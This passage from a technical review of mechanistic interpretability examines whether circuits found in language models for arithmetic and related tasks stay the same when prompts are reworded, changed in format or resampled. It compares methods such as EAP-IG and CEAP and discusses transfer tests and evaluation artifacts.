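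| Study | Wording | Language | Operand size | Operation or relation | Position of operands or subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | six templates per operation, averaged; number words as a check | English | 1 to 300; 1 to 20 for number words | four operations | varies between templates |
| Nikankin and colleagues | one expression in symbols | none | 0 to 300 | four operations, analysed separately | fixed |
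| Kantamneni and Tegmark | one template per model | English instruction, then symbols | 0 to 99 | addition; five other tasks for the helix only | fixed |
| Meng and colleagues | many templates, averaged; rephrasings only for edits | English | does not apply | about 34 relations, averaged | varies; effects grouped by the token's role |
| Geva and colleagues | many templates, averaged | English | does not apply | CounterFact relations, averaged | varies; both orders checked for the flow of information |

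## Finding the arithmetic circuit again on reworded prompts

Stolfo and colleagues found that half of GPT-J's top neurons for sums in digits were also among its top neurons for sums in number words. Whether that is a large overlap depends on how many of the neurons would recur with a second set of problems in digits. If 95% recurred, the change of format would have replaced nearly half the list, but if only 55% did, it would have made almost no difference. The same question applies to any comparison of circuits found separately for each wording or format.

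### How much circuits vary when the wording stays the same

Wu and colleagues report that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), got significantly different circuits from EAP-IG when they drew new prompts from the same distribution. In the same study, paraphrasing the prompts could change the circuit dramatically, even where a person would say the task was the same. Some of the difference between the circuits for two wordings may therefore be instability that would appear without any rewording.

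Wu and colleagues think that part of this instability comes from the scoring formula. EAP-IG takes a plain average of the gradients at even steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. But an activation need not change at an even rate. It may barely move during the first steps and then jump, in which case the early gradients tell us little about the effect of the change. Their own method, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step. Write a₀, a₁, …, a_K for an activation at the start and after each of K steps, and g₀, g₁, … for the gradients at the start of each step. Then

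EAP-IG score = (a_K − a₀) · (g₀ + … + g_{K−1}) / K

CEAP score = g₀ · (a₁ − a₀) + … + g_{K−1} · (a_K − a_{K−1})

In an invented example with two steps, the activation goes from 1 to 1.2 to 3, and the gradients are 5 and 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation by the average gradient, which gives 2 × 3 = 6. CEAP multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient, which gives 5 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8 = 2.8. CEAP's score is lower because the activation hardly moved while the gradient was steep. Wu and colleagues prove that when a model's output is a simple sum of separate contributions, CEAP ranks them in the same order as full activation patching, and that EAP-IG can get the order wrong. Real models are more complicated, so the proof is a reason to prefer CEAP but doesn't guarantee that its ranking will be correct.

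To test the method, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each template from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit for each sample and compared all six pairs. They repeated this on three tasks and four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The CEAP circuits overlapped at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits, and often more, while being about equally faithful. So the noise floor depends partly on the discovery method, and a study that uses a less stable method will tend to find larger differences between wordings.

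How much of a circuit recurs across prompts also depends on the size of its parts. Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of parts for each prompt and measured reuse, the share of a prompt's circuit made up of parts that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. With EAP-IG, median reuse across models and tasks was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. With relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed backwards from the output, the medians were 78.4% and 4.5%. In these models, 10% of the neurons is about 23,000 to 35,000, so 3.9% reuse means that only about 900 to 1,400 neurons in a typical circuit appear in at least half of the task's circuits.

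The neurons in the circuit changed from one addition prompt to the next, even though all the prompts had the same wording. When a part had to appear in at least 85% of the circuits to count as reused, neuron reuse was practically zero, while mean component reuse under EAP-IG was still 60.8%.

A model may add the same way each time even if it reuses few neurons from one prompt to the next. If Nikankin and colleagues are right about heuristic neurons, the sum 42 + 212 relies on neurons for results between 240 and 270, while 10 + 20 uses the same procedure with different neurons. A comparison of wordings should therefore use the same sums in each wording, or average over many sums. Otherwise, a difference between operands can look like a difference between wordings.

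Components are more stable, but their stability is less informative. Li and Subramani switched off each task's circuit and measured how much accuracy fell on that task and on the others. With EAP-IG, switching off a task's own component circuit reduced accuracy on it by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. The gap was 29.4 points for neuron circuits. Addition was a partial exception. When they switched off only the components of the addition circuit that were not in another task's circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. Some components seem to matter for addition in particular, but a high overlap between two whole component circuits could still come mostly from MLP blocks that every task needs.

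Finally, researchers have to use the same circuit-finding method on the original and reworded prompts. Neuron circuits found with EAP-IG and relevance patching for the same task overlapped by only 0.16, even less than the component circuits did. If one research group finds an addition circuit on symbols with EAP-IG, and another finds a circuit on word problems with relevance patching, we can learn almost nothing about word problems from a low overlap between the two.

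### A comparison of wordings against a noise floor

The clearest example of a proper control comes from a different task, in which models rate text, for example by scoring a sentence's grammaticality from 1 to 5. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) split the prompts for each task into two random halves, found a circuit on each half, and measured the overlap of the top 100 edges. They repeated this with ten different splits. The average overlap ranged from 0.22 to 0.78, depending on the model and the task, compared with less than 0.07 for randomly chosen edges.

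Sample size greatly affected how much the circuits overlapped. When Google's Gemma-3-12B rated the sentiment of reviews, circuits found from the two halves of a set of 145 prompt pairs had an overlap of 0.22. With 500 pairs, the overlap was about 0.47. In a study with a small sample, two circuits for the same wording could easily share fewer than half of their edges.

Feldhus and colleagues then reworded the prompts for three tasks in two models. The milder rewording changed only the instruction, for example from "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." The stronger one also renamed the labels in front of the text, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:". The table shows the overlap of the top 100 edges in each case.

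| Model and task | Two halves of the same data | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammaticality | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity of sentences | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whether one sentence follows from another | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammaticality | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity of sentences | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
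| Gemma-3-12B, whether one sentence follows from another | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

They conclude that rewording the instruction changes the circuit about as much as resampling the data. This is true on average, since the means of the first two columns are 0.65 and 0.62. But the comparison somewhat favors that conclusion, because each half contains fewer prompts than the full set and the two halves contain different examples, so the first column includes noise that a comparison of full sets would not. That is probably why Gemma's circuits for grammaticality overlapped more after rewording than across the two halves, which would otherwise make little sense. If the noise floor were measured with full-size samples, rewording the instruction might show a modest effect of its own.

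Renaming the labels had a clearer effect, reducing the mean overlap to 0.42. This matters for arithmetic because researchers put words such as "Compute:" before a sum, or label the question and answer. These labels are easy to overlook, but they may affect the circuit more than the phrasing of the question does.

Feldhus and colleagues also found that the choice of method can affect which circuit is found far more than the wording does. On ten prompt pairs, they compared their gradient-based circuits for Qwen2.5-7B with circuits from ACDC, a slower method that tests edges one at a time. The overlap of the top 200 edges was about 0.03, several times what is expected by chance but much less than the overlap between any two wordings in the table.

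### Circuits that group by template

Wu and colleagues tested whether prompts with the same template have similar circuits. They took 1,000 prompts from a task and used CEAP to find a circuit for each one. Many studies instead average scores over all the templates in a dataset and treat the result as the circuit for the task. Wu and colleagues ran their test in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks. In the first, the model has to choose a singular or plural verb to follow a phrase such as "The book on the table". In the second, it has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. In the third, the greater-than task, it has to complete a range of years with a later year.

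They report that the circuits grouped by template in both models and on all three tasks. Within a template, the circuits for different prompts were mostly very similar. In their most detailed example, verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Averaging over the whole dataset would merge these groups into a single circuit that might not describe either well.

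From this they conclude that "identifying a comprehensive circuit for a particular task may be an unattainable goal", because people can express a task in a practically unlimited number of templates, and different templates activate different circuits. They add that researchers who change a model's behaviour by intervening on a circuit can't count on the same effect with a template they haven't tried. In one example, they patched a circuit they had found on a different prompt. This should have made the model favour plural verbs, but it favoured singular verbs instead.

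The observation is important, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion, because an unlimited number of templates doesn't imply an unlimited number of circuits. For verb agreement, Wu and colleagues list 15 sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version, and in GPT-2 small these gave two groups of circuits. If a hundred more patterns fell into the same two groups, a researcher could describe the task completely with two circuits. Researchers could measure whether the number of groups levels off as they add templates. That measurement would be much better evidence than the number of possible templates.

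The templates differ in structure as well as wording. In the pattern "The book from the authors", the verb depends on the first noun, so the model has to carry information from "book" to the end of the phrase. In "The books that the author", the next verb depends on the last word, so the information is already where the model needs it. The clean and corrupted prompts therefore differ at the first noun in one pattern and at the last noun in the other. Attention heads would probably matter more in the first pattern, even in a model with a single rule for agreement. In arithmetic, this is more like replacing "44 + 22 =" with a word problem that mentions 44 three sentences earlier than like rewording "What is the sum of 44 and 22?" as "How much is 44 plus 22?"

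Greater-than is the most numerical of the three tasks, but it offers the least evidence about wording because Wu and colleagues list only one sentence frame for it: "The [noun] lasted from the year 13xy to the year 13", where xy stands for two digits. They list 14 templates for the task with two people.

Wu and colleagues also infer that the models use redundant algorithms, one for each kind of template. A lack of shared edges isn't enough to establish this, because different parts of a model may carry out the same algorithm, as with the heads that tracked objects in boxes.

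Gao and colleagues had found that sparse models, which are trained so that most of their weights are zero, have smaller circuits, possibly because sparsity forces a model to use one circuit for all templates. Wu and colleagues tested this explanation on sparse models for computer code, with two tasks: closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, and continuing correctly after "else" or "elif". The models still used different circuits for different templates. The overlap between templates increased with sparsity, but so did the overlap between the two tasks, and for the quotation task the two increased to a similar extent. The circuits may have merged, or the models may have had fewer parts to share among all their tasks.

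At the end of the paper, Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would avoid misleading averages. But each task would then have one circuit by definition, and the interesting question would become how many of these tasks make up what people call addition.

### Digits and number words in thirteen models

The most extensive study of this kind on arithmetic is *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* by de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026). They compared problems written in digits with the same problems written in English, Spanish and Italian words. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters from six families (Qwen-3, Llama 3, Gemma-2, Mistral, OLMo-3 and Phi-4). They used 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with two or three numbers of two or three digits, and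 put one solved example in the same format before each problem.

For the corrupted prompt, they swapped every plus for a minus and vice versa, as in "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =". They used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last position of the prompt. Because the operands stay the same in each pair, this leaves out neurons that respond only to an operand. The circuit for a format is the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores.

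De Varda and colleagues scored neurons by their effect on the model's own answers. For example, if a model answered "sixty-four" to the plus version of a problem and "twenty-two" to the minus version, they looked for the neurons that made it more likely to answer "sixty-four" than "twenty-two" on the plus version. Most studies instead score parts of a model by their effect on the correct answer, which makes little sense if the model nearly always gets the problem wrong. Using the model's own answers let them include problems it got wrong, which are usually filtered out. They dropped problems for which the model gave the same answer to both versions or the two prompts had different numbers of tokens.

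An overlap is easier to picture as the share of neurons that two circuits have in common. If two circuits are of equal size and share a fraction s of their neurons, their overlap is s / (2 − s). Turned around, this gives

s = 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap)

so an overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit also occur in the other. Two random selections of 1% of the neurons would share 1% of their members, which corresponds to an overlap of about 0.005.

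| Format | Example | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with the digit circuit | Neurons in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 44 + 22 = | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | forty-four plus twenty-two equals | 36.4% | 0.145 | about 25% |
| Spanish words | cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a | 17.9% | 0.078 | about 14% |
| Italian words | quarantaquattro più ventidue fa | 6.8% | 0.069 | about 13% |
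| Random 1% of neurons | – | – | 0.005 | 1% |

The overlap is about 29 times chance for English and about 14 times chance even for Italian. Chance is again a weak baseline, but this matters less for neurons, because Li and Subramani found almost no overlap between neuron circuits for unrelated tasks, although they used other models and selected neurons differently. So the formats probably share some neurons that are useful for arithmetic. Experiments that move activations between formats also point to shared neurons.

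The other three quarters are harder to interpret because De Varda and colleagues do not report how much two circuits for digits would overlap if each were found on a separate half of the problems. If two such circuits shared 90% of their neurons, most of the difference would come from changing digits to English words, but if they shared only 40%, much of it would be noise. Averaging over many problems should make the circuits fairly stable, but only a split-half comparison could show how stable they are.

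The answer format may also reduce the overlap. The solved example is in the target format, so after "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" the model presumably has to answer in words. Many of the important neurons in late layers promote particular answer tokens. The neuron in Llama3-8B that promotes the tokens from 250 to 259 would be of little use if the answer had to begin with "two hundred". Two formats could therefore share the whole calculation and still differ in the neurons that turn its result into text. However, de Varda and colleagues scored neurons only at the last position, so the overlap does not reflect any differences in how the model works out earlier that "forty-four" means 44.

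### Does using the digit circuit go with getting the answer right?

De Varda and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the overlap predicts accuracy. In every model, the circuit for English words overlapped most with the digit circuit and the circuit for Italian words overlapped least, which matches the order of the accuracies. Across models, those with a larger overlap for English words tended to be more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, but the Italian result was not statistically significant with only 13 models.

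We can't tell from these correlations whether a model fails because it doesn't use the digit circuit, or whether its circuit looks different because it fails. A model that gets 93% of Italian sums wrong is unlikely to have a good circuit for Italian addition, and its top neurons are the ones that led it to wrong answers. The overlap of 0.069 is therefore weak evidence of how a model that could add in Italian would do it. The figure for English is more informative, but the median accuracy in English is still only 36.4%.

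Predictions for single problems provide better evidence because they compare problems within the same model and format. For each problem written in words, de Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the neurons in the digit circuit. A high total means the model relied on these neurons for that problem. In 12 of the 13 models, the total was significantly higher for English problems the model solved than for those it didn't, with a median correlation of 0.38. The result held for 11 models in Spanish and 9 in Italian, with median correlations of 0.32 and 0.29. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in which problems the model solves.

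Models almost never got the answer right when they hardly used the digit circuit, and did better but still often failed when they used it heavily. This would fit with these neurons being necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer, for instance because the model had misread one of the number words.

In the first of several checks on this result, De Varda and colleagues replaced the approximation with actual patching. While the model processed the minus version of a problem, they set the neurons in the digit circuit to their values from the plus version, and measured how far this shifted the model's preference towards its answer to the plus version. Larger shifts were associated with correct answers in 35 of the 38 combinations of model and format they could test, and the association was significant in 32. Random neurons from the same layers gave much weaker correlations. The result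 therefore can't be an artifact of attribution patching alone. But random neurons are a weak control, since most of them do very little. A stronger control would have been important neurons from another task that also ends in a number.

For the other checks they used only Llama-3.1-8B. In one, they compared the digit circuit with two classifiers and two measures of the model's confidence. The classifiers had been trained on 2,000 problems written in digits to predict from the model's activations whether its answer would be right. The circuit did at least as well as either classifier in all three languages, but the model's uncertainty about its next token was a better predictor. Uncertainty accounted for 11.9% of the variation in English (11.0% for the circuit), 20.4% in Spanish (5.3%) and 11.1% in Italian (6.0%). The circuit still added information that uncertainty did not provide.

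They also selected new problems so that the model solved exactly 80% in each format, then found one digit circuit on the 1,600 problems it got right and another on the 400 it got wrong. The first predicted success on problems written in words as well as before, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.38. The second barely predicted it, with correlations from −0.05 to 0.11. The smaller sample may explain part of the gap, because a circuit found on 400 problems is noisier. Still, the result suggests that the usual practice of keeping only solved problems matters, because the resulting circuit may describe only what the model does when it gets a sum right.

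They also tested each format's circuit on every other format, using the same balanced samples, and it predicted success every time. The Italian circuit, for example, predicted which sums written in digits the model would solve. De Varda and colleagues take this as a sign that all four formats draw on a shared arithmetic circuit to different degrees. That is reasonable, but the shared neurons might also do something less specific, such as preparing the model to produce a number. The correlations were 0.30 to 0.53 between the formats in words, but only 0.26 to 0.28 from words to digits. So the circuits for words seem to share something that the digit circuit lacks, which fits the idea that some of these neurons process number words rather than addition.

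De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why the prediction works, and that two formats may use the same neurons without using the same algorithm. They varied the format and the language but not the phrasing. Their English prompts all have the form "forty-four plus twenty-two equals", so we can't tell from the results whether "What is the sum of forty-four and twenty-two?" would lead to the same circuit.

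### Keeping only what the templates share

*The Validation Gap* combines circuits found separately on each template, for the task of checking sums rather than computing them. Each prompt contains a short word problem, a solution such as "5 + 8 = 13", a final answer such as "Jane has 13 apples", and a statement about whether the solution is valid. For each of eight templates with different sentence structures, the researchers scored the edges on 5,000 pairs of prompts, then used another 1,000 pairs to look for the smallest set of highest-scoring edges with a faithfulness between 0.99 and 1.01. These circuits had between 100 and 900 edges, less than 0.1% of all edges in the model.

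The researchers then counted how many of the eight circuits contained each edge, and kept the edges that reached a threshold. A threshold of one gives the union of all the circuits, and a threshold of eight gives the edges they all share. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the best threshold depended on the error the model had to detect. When the error was in the final answer, the 53 edges common to all eight circuits had an average faithfulness of almost 1. When the error was in the sum itself, the researchers used a threshold of five, which kept 245 edges and also gave an average faithfulness of about 1.

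Eight templates led to eight circuits, but a small common core was enough for every template, contrary to what one might expect from Wu and colleagues' results. The task may partly explain this. In every template, the model could compare the digits in "5 + 8 = 13" with those in the final answer, and the circuits contained attention heads that do this. The comparison stays much the same whatever the surrounding sentences. Matching positions also shared labels, so a longer template alone did not make an edge count as different. In addition, every sum had two one-digit numbers and a two-digit result.

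Combining circuits with a threshold of five discards any edge that matters in only four or fewer of the eight templates, however much it matters there. Suppose that four templates rely on one attention head to carry a number and the other four rely on a different head. Neither head's edges would reach the threshold, so the combined circuit could not carry the number. The high average faithfulness suggests that nothing this serious happened here, but the circuit could still do badly on one of the eight templates.

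The combined circuit is also a poor guide to how much the model's processing varies between templates. Reporting only the 53 common edges gives the impression of a single mechanism, because it omits the edges that are evidence of differences. These researchers avoid this problem by reporting the number of edges at every threshold. But they measured the combined circuit's faithfulness on the same eight templates they used to choose its edges. Measuring it on a ninth template would be a harder test.

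## Running a circuit found on one arithmetic prompt on another

Two circuits can share few edges even though each would work on the prompts used to find the other. Researchers can check this by running a circuit on prompts that were not used to find it.

### The greater-than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested a circuit in this way in GPT-2 small. They found it on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. The noun, the century and the start year varied, but the sentence did not. If YY is the two-digit start year and p(y) is the probability of the two-digit number y, they measured the behaviour with

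probability difference = (sum of p(y) for y > YY) − (sum of p(y) for y ≤ YY)

GPT-2 small scored 81.7% on 10,000 of these sentences.

The circuit was found with path patching, a version of activation patching that replaces a component's output only along chosen connections. The replacement activations came from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. If the original start year ends in 32, an MLP block that normally favours end years after 32 then favours those after 01, and the model puts more probability on impossible end years.

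The circuit has seven attention heads and the last four MLP blocks. The heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLP blocks raise the logits of later years. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's, when only the circuit's connections received the real start year, and −36.6% when all the other connections received it instead.

Hanna and colleagues then tried other prompts that can be continued with a two-digit number.

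| Prompt | GPT-2 small's continuation | Performance recovered by the original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | mostly above YY, correctly | 98.8% |
| The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17 | mostly above YY, correctly | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | mostly above YY, correctly | 67.8% |
| The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17 | above YY, wrongly | over 90% |
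| The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7 | above YY, wrongly | over 90% |
| 17YY is smaller than 17 | YY itself, wrongly | the model relies on other parts |

Recovery was 67.8% for the list of numbers. When the researchers looked for the missing parts, they found that the model used the whole original circuit plus one more MLP block and two more heads. Adding these raised recovery to 90.3%. A low score can therefore mean that a circuit is incomplete for the new prompts, even though the model still uses all of it.

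The prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong are more informative. When a sentence gives the end year first, the start year should be lower, but the model uses the same circuit and predicts a higher one. The circuit still counts as faithful on these prompts because faithfulness compares it with the model's behaviour, not with the right answer. Yet the model doesn't use the circuit on "17YY is smaller than 17", where it would give a correct answer. Hanna and colleagues also found that the model uses the circuit on short random sequences of years, which GPT-2 small tends to continue with a higher number even though nothing in the sequence requires one.

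The name "greater-than" therefore overstates what this circuit does. The circuit seems to make later numbers more likely in contexts where numbers usually go up, including many prompts that require a greater-than comparison and some that require a less-than comparison. The researchers place the mechanism somewhere between memorization and general mathematical ability, and say that the MLP blocks could work as a lookup table. If they had tested only the three prompts that the model handles well, the circuit would have looked much more general.

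### Bringing the operands to the last token

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied one stage of arithmetic, the transfer of the operands to the last token. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, they found a sparse set of attention connections that does this for direct arithmetic. The same connections worked on simple text prompts but failed on word problems and Python code.

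A circuit could plausibly stop working there. In "44 + 22 =", every number is an operand and the operation has its own symbol. In a word problem, the model has to work out which numbers matter and what to do with them, so it may need extra parts, as GPT-2 small did for lists of numbers. We can't tell from the failure alone whether the model adds to the old connections or stops using them. Switching them off while the model solves word problems would help us find out. We can also learn little from the failure about the calculation that follows the transfer, and experiments that copy neuron activations between formats suggest that much of this calculation is shared.

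### Transfer between 136 pairs of variants

Rai and colleagues applied this design on a much larger scale, with 32 variants of four tasks: adding numbers, saying which object is in which box, saying who receives a gift, and continuing a repeated list of names. For each variant, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit, keeping the top 5% of edges. They then ran each circuit on 200 test prompts from another variant of the same task that differed in one respect, such as the wording or the number of items.

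Write f(A, B) for the faithfulness of the circuit found on variant A when tested on variant B. They counted the transfer from A to B as a failure if

f(B, B) − f(A, B) > noise floor

The circuit from A has to do about as well on B as the circuit found on B. This is fairer than requiring a fixed score, because on some variants even the variant's own circuit isn't very faithful. The noise floor was estimated by repeatedly drawing two random resamples of the test prompts, scoring the same circuit on both, and taking the 95th percentile of the differences. The median floor was 0.056.

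| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Who receives the gift | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Adding numbers | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated list | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The box task accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Many of its pairs consist of questions about different positions in a list of eight objects. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, the circuit for the first position scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth position, while the eighth position's own circuit scored 0.93.

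Rai and colleagues consider the seven pairs that transfer neither way the strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task. Edge overlap would have been a poor predictor of whether the other pairs transferred one way or both, since its median was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways.

### What one-way transfer can mean

Rai and colleagues suggest that one-way transfer may occur because the mechanism for one variant includes the mechanism for the other, or because the two are distinct but share some parts. The greater-than circuit is an example of the first. A circuit for lists of numbers would contain everything needed for the year sentences, so it would presumably work on them, but the circuit for year sentences recovered only 67.8% on lists. A researcher who tested only the list circuit on year sentences would conclude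 that the circuit carries over.

One-way transfer may only mean that the discovery method found a better circuit on one variant than on the other. In GPT-2 small, one variant of the gift task names the giver first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and another uses the passive, as in "John was given a drink by". The giver-first circuit scored 0.85 on both kinds of sentence. The passive circuit scored 0.72 on giver-first sentences and 0.52 on passive ones. This pair counts as one-way transfer, but the giver-first circuit is better on both variants, so there is no need to suppose that the model has two mechanisms.

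The noise floor does not rule this out, because it reflects only the choice of test prompts, and a new sample of discovery prompts could also change the circuit. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) reports an extreme case from the gift task. EAP-IG failed to find a faithful circuit on one prompt, but the circuits it found on paraphrases of that prompt were small and faithful on the original prompt. Wu and Barez attribute such failures to noisy gradients and to scoring edges one at a time, which ignores how edges work together.

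If two variants really use different mechanisms, each circuit should do relatively better on its own prompts. Rai and colleagues don't report such a measure, but we can calculate one from their published scores:

own-prompt advantage = f(A, A) + f(B, B) − f(A, B) − f(B, A)

If one circuit is better by the same amount on both variants, the advantage is zero. For the giver-first and passive sentences, the advantage is 0.85 + 0.52 − 0.85 − 0.72 = −0.20, so there is no sign of specialization. But when names were replaced with labels such as "Person X", neither circuit transferred in GPT-2 small, and the advantage is 0.73 + 0.83 − 0.56 − 0.60 = 0.40.

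### Five pairs for addition

Rai and colleagues tested addition only in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared three wordings with one another, one of those wordings with symbols, and sums of two numbers with sums of three. Circuits transferred in both directions for three of these five pairs and in one direction for the other two. The table shows the faithfulness scores for the three wordings.

| Circuit found on | Tested on "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" | Tested on "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" | Tested on "How much is 20 plus 40?" |
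|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the addition of" | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| "What is the sum of" | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| "How much is" | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The largest shortfall here is 0.03, when the "How much is" circuit is run on "What is the sum of". A difference this small can count as a failed transfer because the noise floors for addition were only 0.013 to 0.031. But the "What is the sum of" circuit has the highest score in every column, and the own-prompt advantage is zero for each pair of wordings.

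The circuit found on symbolic problems such as "10 + 50 =" scored 0.93 on symbolic problems and 1.00 on "What is the addition of" prompts. The circuit found on the "What is the addition of" prompts scored 0.90 on symbolic problems and 0.97 on its own prompts. The symbol circuit scored 0.03 higher on both, so again neither circuit has a particular advantage on the prompts it was found on.

How well circuits transfer between sums of two and three numbers depends on the method used to find them. With EAP-IG, the two-number and three-number circuits both scored 0.93 on sums of two numbers and 0.90 on sums of three. With the simpler attribution formula, the three-number circuit worked on both kinds of sum, but the two-number circuit scored 0.83 on sums of three, compared with 0.91 for the three-number circuit. Rai and colleagues also show this kind of one-way transfer for circuits they found after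 grouping the prompts automatically. Their main comparison shows no sign that longer sums need extra circuit parts, although that would make sense.

These scores are high compared with those of circuits for other tasks. On addition, circuits for the box and gift tasks scored 0.12 and 0.15, and the circuit for continuing a list scored 0.55. The addition circuits also worked on each other's prompts even though many of their edges differed. The circuits for addition in symbols and addition as a verbal question had an edge overlap of 0.35, compared with 0.58 for circuits found on separate halves of one variant's prompts. An overlap of 0.35 means that about half of each circuit's edges also occur in the other. These shared edges may account for most of the circuits' performance, which researchers could test by running only those edges.

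The test is rather lenient, however. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has roughly a million edges between its components, so a circuit with 5% of them has about 50,000 and may include parts for several wordings. Rai and colleagues' corrupted prompts also make the test easier because they change only the operands. The rest of the model still receives the information that this is an addition question, so the circuit's success doesn't show that the model uses the same edges to recognize addition in different wordings.

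Five pairs are also very few. Even if 45% of all possible pairs of addition prompts failed in both directions, five independent pairs would include no such failure about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). These five pairs aren't independent, because they reuse the same five variants in one model. None of the variants is a word problem like those on which Mamidanna and colleagues' connections failed, and none uses number words, code or another language.

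### Mixing prompts and grouping them

One could try to avoid dependence on a template by finding a single circuit on many kinds of prompt at once. The risk is that one circuit can be faithful to quite different tasks, as Rai and colleagues' circuit was for a mixture of additions and box questions.

The mixed circuit may be faithful to both tasks because it contains edges from both single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both of those circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. Mixed circuits aren't always faithful to both tasks, however. With the simpler attribution formula, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on box questions. Even if a circuit found on a mixture of symbols and word problems were faithful to both, that wouldn't show that the model solves them in the same way.

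Rai and colleagues' remedy is to group the prompts before looking for circuits:

1. Score every edge separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these sets into 20 numbers per prompt and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar numbers.
4. Find one circuit for each group with the usual method.

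The algorithm groups prompts without using task or variant labels. On mixtures of different tasks, every group it formed in all three models contained prompts from only one task. It worked less well within tasks, where the researchers had to set the number of groups because the automatic rule split the prompts too finely. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in both directions, the algorithm largely separated the two variants, but the resulting circuits showed a clear division in only four cases, compared with two for random groups. For the other pairs, its groups were not consistently better than random ones.

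In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the algorithm perfectly separated addition prompts written in symbols from those written as verbal questions, and sums of two numbers from sums of three. Yet the circuits found on these variants were almost interchangeable under EAP-IG. The scores for single prompts evidently differ in ways that barely affect whether a circuit works. The same doubt applies to Wu and colleagues' finding that circuits for single prompts, including greater-than prompts, cluster by template. A cluster is a reason to test whether circuits transfer, and Rai and colleagues likewise treat their groups as hypotheses.

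### Good scores for the wrong reason

A circuit can also succeed on new prompts in a way the full model does not. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found an example in the best-known circuit for the gift task in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues, who discovered the circuit, had described it as finding the names in the sentence, discarding any that occur twice, and outputting the one that is left. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", this leaves Mary.

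The procedure should fail if Mary is also mentioned twice. To test this, Nainani and colleagues inserted "Mary was happy" before the last sentence, and in another variant they also added "Mary sat on a bench". They used 200 prompts of each kind and measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's.

| Mentions of Mary | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
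|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The extra mentions made the task harder for the full model, but the circuit still did about as well as before because of how researchers test it. Some of its heads detect that a name has occurred before. In the original sentences only John is repeated, so the circuit includes the connections that bring the second "John" to these heads, but not the connections from other words. During the test, researchers replace everything that travels along the missing connections with averages, so the circuit can't detect that Mary is repeated too, and it always suppresses John. In the full model, one of these heads divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

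Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after the second mention of the subject, and describe it as a by-product of the test. They still conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. They also searched for new circuits on the changed sentences. These contained every component of the original, and the edge overlap was 92% with two mentions of Mary and 85% with three. This overlap suggests that the model probably does reuse the circuit, and it is better evidence than the old circuit's high scores, which are poor evidence of reuse.

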